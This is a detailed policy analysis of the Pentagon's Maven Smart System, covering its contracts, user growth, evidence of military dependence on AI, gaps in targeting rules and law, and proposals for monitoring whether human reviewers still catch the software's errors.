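In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for Maven, worth up to $480 million. The contract would give thousands of users access to Maven at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or in a field such as transport (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying it expected demand to grow. By 2026 all 11 combatant commands were using Maven, according to Defense One.

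Both amounts are ceilings. Under this type of contract, the government orders as needed and may spend well below the limit. The higher ceiling means officials wanted room to buy almost three times as much, but it doesn't show how much they had bought.

Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 gave the Pentagon until the end of September to make the Maven Smart System a program of record. Besides affecting the budget, that status signals to the armed services that they should start organising training and maintenance, as Probasco explained in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. The memo contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. One was to transfer management of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency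 (NGA) to the Pentagon's AI office, and another was to move Maven's contracts into an existing Army agreement.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it met the 30 September deadline. On 22 September, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. The label "program of record" is a poor guide in any case, because Palantir wrote in 2024 that Maven had become one the year before, and the US Marine Corps was already using the label six months before Feinberg's memo. Part of the confusion arises because "Maven" can mean either the whole programme, including its image-recognition models, or just the software platform.

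The budget figures are also ambiguous. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing attacks. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* says this sum covers five years. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, summarising a DefenseScoop report, describes a request for more than $2 billion in command-and-control licences and support, including more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven.

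The $1.3 billion ceiling works out to about $260 million a year over the life of the contract. If the requested $1.5 billion covers five years, it comes to $300 million a year, a modest rise. If it covers one year, it is nearly six times the earlier average. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that budget officials attributed the increase to Maven's move from "rapidly deployed product to program of record", an explanation consistent with either period. The funding also depends on approval by Congress.

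### How fast the number of users grew

Three public user counts show how quickly Maven has spread. The doubling time is the number of months between two counts, multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. From May 2025 to January 2026, the number of users grew by a factor of 2.5 in eight months, which gives a doubling time of about six months.

| Date | Users | Doubling time since the previous count |
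|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 20,000 | |
| January 2026 | about 50,000 | 6.1 months |
| September 2026 | over 100,000 | 8 months |

According to CSIS, Palantir claims that the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years. The first interval fits that claim almost exactly, but growth then slowed, and over the full 16 months the number doubled every 6.9 months on average. At Palantir's pace, 20,000 users would have grown to about 127,000 by September. "Over 100,000" could mean 127,000, but an official boasting about growth would probably have given the higher number. The counts are imprecise enough to change these results. For example, if Maven had 24,000 users in May 2025, the first doubling took about seven and a half months.

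James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, linked the latest growth in Maven's users to the Iran war. "Then Epic Fury kicks off, and now we're up to over 100,000," he said, in Harper's account. The war may well have brought in users, and the average number of new ones rose from about 3,750 a month before January to 6,250 a month after it. But growth slowed in percentage terms, and at the earlier rate Maven would have reached about 125,000 users by September without a boost from the war.

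Someone who logs in once for a training exercise may count as a user in these totals. The Marine Corps has published a more useful figure, for use in a single month. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 summit on the system, according to Terrill. That was roughly 3 percent of the 170,000 or so Marines on active duty, although the service already had a licence for unlimited accounts at most of its major commands. Since 1 October the licence has covered every command, including the reserves. It now also extends beyond the secret network to the unclassified and top-secret ones, a source told Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The new licence lets many more Marines log in, but it doesn't show how many do.

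A military unit can depend heavily on AI even if few of its members use it. Suppose a division has 15,000 Marines, and the 60 who plan its artillery and air strikes all do so in Maven. Only 0.4 percent of the division uses the system, but all of its strikes may depend on it.

Computing records measure activity more directly than the number of user accounts does. In a June 2026 court filing, Stanley wrote that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model handles, and Stanley put the total at about 1.5 billion words. Reading that much every day would take 12,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. But much of the text may be repeated, because several analysts may put the same report through a model, and software often resends the whole conversation with each new question. The total is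 therefore a poor estimate of how much the staff would have to read without the models.

Stanley also had a reason to make the models sound important. The government wanted a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a gas power plant that supplies the data centres behind xAI's model Grok (Terrill 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). Stanley argued that if xAI could not keep improving Grok, the Pentagon would be less able to carry out its mission. That comes close to an official admission of dependence on one supplier, but it was an argument in a legal dispute, and it concerned future upgrades more than the immediate effect of losing Grok. Stanley also credited Grok with helping to strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, whereas CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions until then, so even with a court filing, outsiders can't tell which model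 did what.

### Which records show dependence

Spending and licences are evidence that militaries have adopted AI. Showing that they depend on it requires evidence about the alternative, such as whether the old software still runs, whether anyone still learns the old method, or whether the people who used it still have jobs. The table below is ordered from the weakest evidence of dependence to the strongest.

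| Record | What it shows | Example from Maven | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ceiling or budget request | Officials want room to buy more | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | How much they spend |
| Licence | Who may log in | All Marine commands since October 2026 | Who does log in |
| Active users | Who works with the system | 5,500 Marines in a month | Whether they could work another way |
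| Changed training course | What new officers learn | Army staff college | Whether the old method is still on the timetable |
| Order to use the system | It is now the official way to do a task | Marine situation reports | Whether units keep up the old way as well |
| Retired systems or cut posts | Alternatives have gone | "Six, eight, ten" systems replaced | How quickly anyone could restore them |
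| No money for a fallback | Nobody is paying to keep another way open | No clear public example | Whether classified funds pay for one |

The Army's training plans show how easily evidence that AI has spread can be confused with evidence that decisions depend on it. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes an eight-hour practical course for operators and a plan to put Maven in the core curriculum for mid-career officers at the staff college. One of the college's officials said graduates needed "system parity" with the units they would join. This is sensible, because an officer who can't use a headquarters' main system is of little help there. But the timetable has a fixed number of hours, so Maven training has to replace something. If it replaces a lecture on another subject, officers still know how to plan by hand. If it replaces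 the exercise in planning by hand, the college has started to remove the fallback. Comparing the timetables before and after the change would show which it replaced.

The Marine Corps has gone further with situation reports, in which a unit tells higher headquarters what it is doing. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) made ODIN, an application inside Maven, the official way to file them from 7 July 2026. Commanders had to activate their Maven licences to comply. Until then, units at every level wrote narrative reports and merged them by hand, which took up "valuable operational time", according to officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026). Now Marines enter data in set fields, and AI tools combine it into a continuously updated dashboard, as Terrill (2026) explains in *Marines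 expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*.

The announcement mentions no other way to report if Maven is down, though the separate order containing the detailed instructions may include one. Without Maven, a unit could presumably still report by radio or email, but a staff officer would have to combine a dozen separate reports into one picture. The second skill is more likely to fade, and in two or three years few junior officers may ever have used it.

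Stanley's remark that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems is stronger evidence than any user count, but it leaves unclear whether the Pentagon has switched those systems off. In a demonstration in March, he said that decision-makers used to look at eight or nine systems a day and that Maven fused them into one display. The old systems may still be running and feeding that display. Unless the Pentagon has switched them off, staff who lost Maven could go back to them, provided they still had accounts and remembered how to use them.

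A list of the replaced systems would help settle the matter, because outsiders could look for each one in next year's budget. Stenson gives the Army's Command Post Computing Environment as an example of the older software whose tasks Maven automates. If the Army keeps paying for it and training people on it, soldiers can go back to it.

Job cuts are harder to connect to Maven. No public evidence shows that officials cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff because the software could do the work. The evidence of dependence would be stronger if an official staffing table showed that a targeting cell had been cut from 200 posts to 40 because of Maven.

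Public documents describe some backup plans, mostly for keeping the AI available. Mazol wants secure, government-owned data centres, with portable computing near the front. DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* describes Marines working out how to use Maven's data over weak or jammed connections. Both measures would help a unit that had lost its network link, but not if the software itself were wrong or Palantir stopped supporting it.

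In July 2026 the Marine Corps also published a list of standard software, including Maven and the Pentagon's AI site GenAI.mil, so that units need not buy "redundant solutions" (U.S. Marine Corps, *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual*, 2026). Budget officers use "redundant" to mean wasteful, but engineers use it to mean having a spare, as Emil Michael did when he said he needed redundancy among AI models. A second program that does the same job as Maven is an extra expense but also a backup, so a service that cuts duplicates to save money may lose its backups.

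Dependence probably also varies between commands. DefenseScoop asked all 11 whether Maven's change to a program of record could disrupt their work. Most declined to answer or sent the question to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. A spokesperson for Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, called Maven "one of several tools" it used, which is weak evidence that the command has alternatives.

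### Errors in intelligence reports

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in June 2025 that "no human hands" took part in producing some of its AI-generated reports. Nobody at the agency reviews those reports, so it has no approval rate or error-catch rate for them. The first person who could spot a mistake is the reader, who may not have the original images.

Suppose a model compares two satellite images and reports that an armoured brigade has left its barracks, when its vehicles are actually still there, under a new roof. A commander moves the drone watching the barracks elsewhere. An analyst at another headquarters cites the report in a longer assessment. A month later, a language model finds the report and the assessment and presents them as two sources that agree. Correcting the first report wouldn't correct the others unless someone had recorded where each claim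 came from.

A mistaken intelligence report can go unnoticed much longer than a mistaken strike, because a strike leaves wreckage and often witnesses, while the report's only effect may be that nobody carries out a search. The NGA's label for AI-generated reports would help more if it stayed attached to sentences quoted elsewhere.

Maven also has a tool for deciding which intelligence the United States can share with other countries. It includes a library of disclosure rules that runs on a language model, and it can send releasable reports automatically, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. A mistake could expose a secret source or keep a warning from an ally, which would have no way of noticing that the report was missing.

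### Errors in ammunition forecasts

Stanley said the Iran war showed the Pentagon that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to Defense One. At the average pace of the first 38 days, 90 days of war would mean striking about 31,000 targets. Maven already helps with some supply and readiness questions, but Stanley also wants it to trace materials back through factories and their suppliers, and to plan for wars of 120 and 180 days. Until that works, the Pentagon probably depends on Maven much less for logistics than for targeting.

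A separate Army contract is a clearer case of planned dependence. In September 2026 the Army awarded a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million to build software that will manage ammunition from production to use, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*. The software will replace nine older systems that the Army wants to retire. Palantir has 12 months to develop it and will support it for five more years. The public therefore has about a year's notice that nine alternatives are due to disappear, which is far more precise than anything officials have said about Maven.

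Accuracy is little reason to keep the older systems. According to an Army journal, their forecasts often relied on assumptions and past trends, and the people who plan a unit's ammunition might not learn of a change in its training schedule. Better software could help a good deal, and it would be easier to judge if the Army measured the error in current forecasts before switching the old systems off. Otherwise nobody will know whether a later shortage is worse than the old systems would have produced.

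An error in such a forecast can stay hidden for weeks. Suppose a headquarters stores enough shells for 90 days at the predicted rate of fire, but the guns use 25 percent more than predicted. The shells run out on day 72. If the dashboard estimates the remaining stock from the same faulty prediction, it will still show an 18-day supply when the depot is empty. Anyone who counted the shells in the third week would have found the gap in time to order more. But a staff that trusts the dashboard may have stopped counting, and the commander may then call off an attack for lack of ammunition without learning that software was part of the reason.

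### Errors in office work

GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini and later added tools from OpenAI and xAI. Its role in decisions is less obvious than Maven's because people use it for tasks such as drafting and summarising, not for approving strikes. But a summary it writes can end up in a briefing, and the person being briefed may not know that a model wrote it.

As in targeting, having several suppliers doesn't help an office whose staff can no longer do the work themselves, and a count of GenAI.mil's users wouldn't show whether staff had lost that ability. It would help to know whether offices had shortened their deadlines, for example from a day to an hour for a report. If staff can meet a deadline only with the tool, they will miss it when they lose the tool, even if they all remember how to do the work.

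The Pentagon is also exploring AI for drafting contracts and giving legal advice, with people still involved. Stanley said about 90 percent of the wording in many agreements was standard. The danger is mostly in the other 10 percent. Suppose a model updates a software contract and omits the clause requiring the supplier to return the military's data in a usable form. The reviewer recognises the standard wording around the gap and signs. The omission does no harm until, years later, the Pentagon wants to change suppliers and can't take its data with it.

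### What the records hide

Buying software by licence leaves fewer records than buying equipment. If the Army wants a new radar on a vehicle, it usually has to order one, and the order may appear in a budget. Palantir can add a function to Maven overnight under the existing licence. Stanley sees this as an advantage, since the Pentagon can pay for a licence and "just iterate inside of that license period". But Maven could also go from displaying targets to ranking them without a new contract that outsiders could find.

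Faster purchasing reduces the paperwork further. Stanley said that flexible agreements outside the normal procurement rules, along with online marketplaces, had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to days. On one marketplace, a five-minute video can satisfy the requirement for competition. There are good reasons to avoid a slow process that produces hundreds of pages, but the public used to learn from some of those pages what the military wanted the software to do. Moving Maven's contracts into the Army's wider agreement could hide more, because Maven's orders would be among many others. When Vincent asked for the value of the contract behind the Marines' October expansion, the Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer.

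Public accounts differ on who owns Maven. The Marine Corps' October message describes it as a government-owned platform, operated by a contractor, whose data and interfaces belong to the Pentagon. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". The difference would matter in a dispute between the Pentagon and Palantir. The Pentagon could move data it owns to another company's software, but it might not have the right to keep running the program that makes the data usable. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Palantir the supplier of the military's main command platform "would lock them in for a decade."

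Some of the missing information may not exist even in classified records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and was not measuring progress towards specific goals. Maven is now central to that effort. Without a goal such as "plan 300 strikes a day with this many people", officials can't say how far short they would fall if they lost the software. The absence of fallback funding from public documents is only weak evidence that there is none, because classified budgets might contain it.

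### NATO and Israel

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought its own version of Maven for the command that runs its military operations, about six months after setting out what it needed. It did not publish a price. The purchase shows that NATO wanted the system and could buy it quickly, but not how many officers use it each day or which older tools they gave up.

Smaller allies may find it harder to maintain a way of working without the software. Stanley said allies often lack the Pentagon's resources, experience and scale. A country with 30 imagery analysts can't easily set ten aside to practise without the software. But a headquarters that adopted Maven recently still has people who remember how they worked before, so recording a baseline may be easier for NATO now than for the American commands that have used the system for years.

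Outsiders know little about what the Israeli army paid for Lavender and the Gospel or how many people have accounts, but officers have described a demand for targets that the army could not have met with its older checks. This is better evidence of dependence than any of Maven's contracts, because it shows what the staff would have lacked without the software. However, it comes from interviews, and the army disputes important parts of it.

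## Do doctrine and law set a standard that can be checked?

When asked whether officers still exercise judgment over AI, the Pentagon usually points to its rules. An inspector could check a headquarters against those rules only if a violation would be observable, ideally before a strike went wrong.

The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase dates from the first version, in 2012. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept it unchanged in the 2023 revision and that it had been central to the American position in United Nations talks.

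### What the directive requires

The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but it does not define an appropriate level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify this.

The requirement also applies mainly to a weapon's design. Suppose a missile launcher's screen shows the video behind each target and has a large cancel button. An officer who approves every target in two seconds has had the chance to use judgment and hasn't taken it, but the launcher still meets the requirement. Two other duties address officers' conduct more directly. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must do so with "appropriate care". An inspector can check the training certificate, but the directive offers no way to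 measure care.

Other parts of the directive are much easier to check. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. A missing approval is a clear breach, unless the deputy defence secretary has waived the requirement because of an urgent military need. Before troops receive the weapon, the officials must also confirm that a "monitoring regime" is in place to spot changes in the surroundings, the data or how people use the weapon that could lead to failures. The glossary lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. A programme that tracked whether crews still caught the machine's mistakes would therefore fit the directive well, but the directive doesn't specifically require one.

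The directive's main purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It is unclear whether this definition covers the typical result of automation bias. If software labels a farm truck as a launcher and an officer approves the strike, the officer intended to hit that truck and was wrong only about what it was. A lawyer could argue, however, that the officer never intended to attack a farmer. Officials counting unintended engagements could therefore include every such mistake or none, depending on which reading they chose.

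The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it sets out how officials can approve such a weapon. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited it as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

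### Does it cover Maven?

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to function. Maven has no weapons of its own, so on an ordinary reading the directive doesn't apply to it.

This leads to odd results, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that Maven also performs, such as "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets". The directive applies to software built into a missile launcher that flags a truck and ranks it third. If Maven does the same on a computer at headquarters, and an officer sends the target to that launcher, the directive applies to the launcher but probably not to Maven.

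Maven might count as part of a weapon system when it sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, as in the Palantir representative's example. Even then, the combined system would count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected each target, so it would need realistic testing and trained operators but not the three senior approvals or the checks that go with them.

The directive may soon change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The rewrite was due by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

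Hegseth's orders from January 2026 make the content of these rules more important. One memo encouraged every part of the Pentagon to become "AI-first". An order dated 9 January called for a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If suppliers can't set limits in their contracts, as Anthropic tried to, the only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's own policies.

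### Who has to validate a target

Targeting doctrine applies to a truck whether Maven or an analyst found it. American joint doctrine, which all the services share, requires two separate checks. In vetting, intelligence staff assess whether the evidence about the target is accurate. In validation, the commander's staff confirm that a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page edition of the detailed standards. That edition included a warning to staff, in bold type, that failing to exercise due diligence could, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions".

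These rules are easier to check than the directive's phrase about judgment. If the military strikes a planned target and its file has no record of vetting, someone has broken the rules. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* answers critics by pointing to this kind of procedure, arguing that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander decides. But a complete file shows only that people carried out each step, not how well they did it. If Albergotti's sources are right, American analysts and military lawyers had examined the compound in Minab, and the school was still on the list.

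The Pentagon approved revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't read the new version. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the new doctrine provides for AI to start some steps under a person's supervision, whereas a person starts every action under the existing procedures. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That can be true even if software opens a target folder, fills it in and puts it in the queue, in which case the first person to think about the target might be the one who approves it.

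The Air Force's targeting doctrine is public. Its latest revision adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). An inspector could check whether a headquarters has assigned anyone to this work, which would be useful to know given the reported cuts to Central Command's civilian casualty team.

### What the law leaves to people

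CNN reported that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the kill chain. The law does place duties on the people who plan and approve attacks. The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties most fully. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but the ICRC regards the main duties as customary law, which binds every state.

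One duty is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. For a truck that could drive away within minutes, verification may mean a second look at the video. For a building that has been on a list for ten years, it could include recent satellite pictures and an internet search.

Planners must also take precautions to limit civilian harm, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until the truck is on an empty road. They have to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Finally, they must judge proportionality by weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage.

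The ICRC holds that people must make these judgments and that technical indicators cannot replace them. A label such as "launcher, 87 percent" is at most an estimate of what the object is. It doesn't show how much destroying the launcher would help the campaign, or whether that benefit would justify the danger to a family next door. More accurate software could improve the estimate but still couldn't determine whether the harm would be excessive.

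The "reasonable commander" test protects officers who make honest mistakes in difficult conditions. It also means that civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach, so an investigator has to find out what the officer knew and what else the officer could have checked.

Suppose an officer approves the strike on the farm truck without opening the video, which plainly shows hay. If opening it would have taken ten seconds and nothing else was urgent, the officer has probably failed to do everything feasible. The case is harder if 200 other targets were waiting. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for a commander who decides to strike 1,000 buildings on the first day of a war than for a ship's crew with a missile coming towards it, because the commander chose the time pressure and the crew did not. The duties also apply to planners, so an investigator could reasonably look for the breach in the plan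 instead of in the officer's failure to open the video.

AI could raise or lower the legal standard. If software can compare old and new pictures of every building on a list within an hour, a commander who skips the comparison will find it harder to argue that doing it was impracticable. But what counts as reasonable also depends on what other commanders do. If most of them accept the software's labels without checking, a court may come to see that as normal practice.

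The legal test is also a poor early warning. It applies to one attack at a time, usually afterward, and investigators need records that the military may not have kept. A targeting cell whose reviewers have stopped catching errors may be breaking the law every day, but nobody is likely to investigate until a strike hits the wrong building.

### What states have agreed

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It isn't legally binding, but it covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias.

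A state that gave no such training would clearly fall short, but one that gave everyone a one-hour lecture could say it had complied, whether or not the lecture worked. The students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after their training. The declaration sets no level of performance that trained people must reach, and no outside body inspects the results.

America's allies use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several versions. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", related British doctrine calls for "meaningful human control", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British and American officers in a joint headquarters could work under different wording, and an inspector would struggle to say whose standard was stricter.

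Drafts from the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have included measures against automation bias among the people who operate such weapons. A conference that ended on 21 November 2026 could have started negotiations on a treaty, but it produced a weaker decision. The 128 countries in the weapons convention that hosts the talks will "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of experts will report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding, though the ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year.

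JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Decisions require consensus, which let Russia block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

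Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect Maven, since a person approves each strike. The treaty talks take place under a convention on weapons, and software that recommends targets isn't usually considered a weapon. So there are no separate negotiations on decision-support software, although armed forces already use it on a large scale.

### What Congress might require

Several proposals in Congress would give inspectors more to check. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific duties. Liang reported that systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

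If the clauses applied to Maven, a missing record would be a breach that an inspector could find before anyone was hurt. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators could also see whether the label came from a model or from an old database. But the clauses deal mostly with autonomous weapons, and it isn't clear how far they would apply to decision support.

The House committee's version is clearer about that. It would direct the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It specifically includes target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". But the text leaves most of the details to the Pentagon,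 which could comply by applying the same undefined phrase to Maven.

Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the Senate bill would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). To show that the Pentagon had broken this rule, someone would have to find a strike in which no person took part. The Pentagon would still comply if an officer approved 80 targets an hour without reading them.

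Just Security compared six Senate bills on military AI and found that none fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time and information a reviewer needs. Some do include tests that a system could fail. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, for example, would require evidence that AI used for decisions about force makes no more errors than trained people do. An early version of Maven would have failed that test. It correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts.

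Slotkin's test is useful for deciding whether software is ready, but it doesn't measure oversight. Suppose analysts working alone mislabel ten vehicles in 100, and the software mislabels eight. The software passes whether reviewers catch half its errors or accept every label, even though four errors get through in the first case and all eight in the second.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require extra human review of uncertain or unusual outputs. An inspector could check compliance by looking for uncertain outputs that nobody had reviewed. The requirement would do little about the most dangerous mistakes, in which the software gives a wrong output a high confidence score.

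The Senate committee also adopted a proposal by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills." This is the proposal most relevant to whether people lose the ability to work without AI. The assessment would be most useful if the Pentagon tested people with the software switched off instead of only surveying them.

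*Report on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conduct of Military Strikes* (Ansari, 2026) proposed that the Pentagon tell Congress how it used AI in strikes in the Iran war between 28 February and 10 June. The Pentagon's report would be due 60 days after the defence bill became law. A single report could show which steps used AI, but not whether review was getting worse.

Most of these proposals were still far from passing Congress when the committees finished their work in June. A new law would also need people to enforce it. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

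### Should the wording stay flexible?

The table lists the clearest breach that an inspector could find under each standard. The last two rows are proposals.

| Standard | Observation that would show a breach | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon in service without the required approvals | An operator who has time to judge but doesn't, and probably any use of Maven |
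| Targeting doctrine | A planned strike with no record of vetting or validation | A complete file that nobody examined carefully |
| Law of war | Proof that a commander skipped a feasible check or expected clearly excessive harm | Poor review that never comes to a court's attention |
| Political Declaration | No training for the people who use military AI | Training that has no effect |
| Senate records clause | No record of why a system selected a target | A full record of a bad decision |
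| Slotkin's bill | Software that makes more errors than trained people | Accurate software whose remaining errors nobody catches |

An inspector could find any of these breaches and still have no idea whether a targeting cell's reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

Supporters of flexible wording have good reasons for it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that the text was meant to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds said that an AI policy can be outdated within six months. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but worries that controls will stay in place after the software has improved.

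The appropriate amount of judgment also varies. A rule requiring ten minutes of review for every target would be reasonable for a building on a list, but a ship's crew could die if they had to follow it when a missile was 40 seconds away. An officer could also evade the rule by waiting ten minutes with the video closed. If a headquarters were instead required to catch a fixed share of errors, it could do so by using easy test cases.

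These are good arguments against writing one number into a directive for the whole Pentagon, but they don't justify having no measure anywhere. Suppose reviewers in one targeting cell catch 80 percent of planted errors, and those in another catch 10 percent. Under the present wording, both commanders can report that their staff exercise appropriate judgment. The second commander may sincerely believe it, because without a measure they have no warning that anything is wrong.

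The Pentagon could keep the flexible phrase and still require each command to write down what it means in practice. Before using a system, the command would set out which evidence a reviewer must open for each type of decision, how many targets one person can review in a shift, and what share of planted errors reviewers should catch. A ship's crew would have a different standard from a cell that plans strikes on buildings, and either could revise its standard when the software changed. The numbers could stay secret from the enemy as long as inspectors could see them. Some commands would probably set low standards, but an inspector could compare them with stricter commands doing the same work and ask why their standards were lower.

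## What monitoring would show lost oversight before a crisis

If a command set a target for the share of errors its reviewers should catch, it would still have to check whether they met it. Mistaken strikes come too late to show this, and many are never discovered. Monitoring has to detect the loss of oversight while the software is still mostly right and the results still look good.

No single number can do that, because each one can also change for harmless reasons.

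| Indicator | Source | Who can see it | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-catch rate | Planted test cases | Examiners and the command | It falls between two tests | The second test was harder, or half the reviewers are new |
| Review time against workload | Timestamps in the software | The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and probably Palantir | The typical time shrinks as the queue grows, for the same type of target | A better display, or more checking by another office |
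| Share of reviews in which someone opened the source data | Log of opened files | The same three | It falls on busy days and stays low on quiet ones | The summary page now plays the video |
| Independent second review | A sample that another analyst judges without seeing the software's label | The command and inspectors | The second analyst finds many errors that the first reviewer approved | Bad weather made that month's pictures unclear |
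| Results of withdrawal tests | Exercises with the software off | Examiners and the command | The unit misses the output it set beforehand | The war plan now demands more |
| Age of underlying records | Dates in target files | Analysts and the command | Officers approve older and older entries, or dismiss alerts without a new check | The entries are runways and dams, which seldom change use |
| Funded fallback | Budgets, staffing tables, course timetables | Congress, its auditors and partly the public | Money or posts for the old method disappear | The money has moved to a different backup |

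Some of this data already exists. Target files have dates, and Maven probably records when each request moves from one person to the next. Budgets and timetables exist too, though they are scattered. For Maven's reviewers, planted test cases, second reviews without the label and withdrawal tests with a set standard appear to be only proposals.

Official plans focus on the software. According to DefenseScoop, Steve Feinberg wrote in his March memo that making Maven a program of record would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". It is unclear whether those standards will cover the people who review Maven's output. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. That assessment, like the accuracy test in Senator Slotkin's bill, may not show whether reviewers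 catch the model's errors.

Two sets of proposals come closer. CSET recommends that people who use decision support in lethal operations pass an examination, and that their units be certified regularly and share performance data with outside testers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person accountable for each engagement and logs that an auditor can follow. They would also require people to review every AI-generated target "carefully", but an inspector would need something like the first four rows of the table to check that.

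### How airports measure attention

Airport screeners also spend their shifts looking at items that are nearly all fine. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software that the US aviation authority was introducing to test screeners as they work. The software sometimes adds a stored picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it added the threat. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. If the screener lets a bag with an added picture through, the software records a miss.

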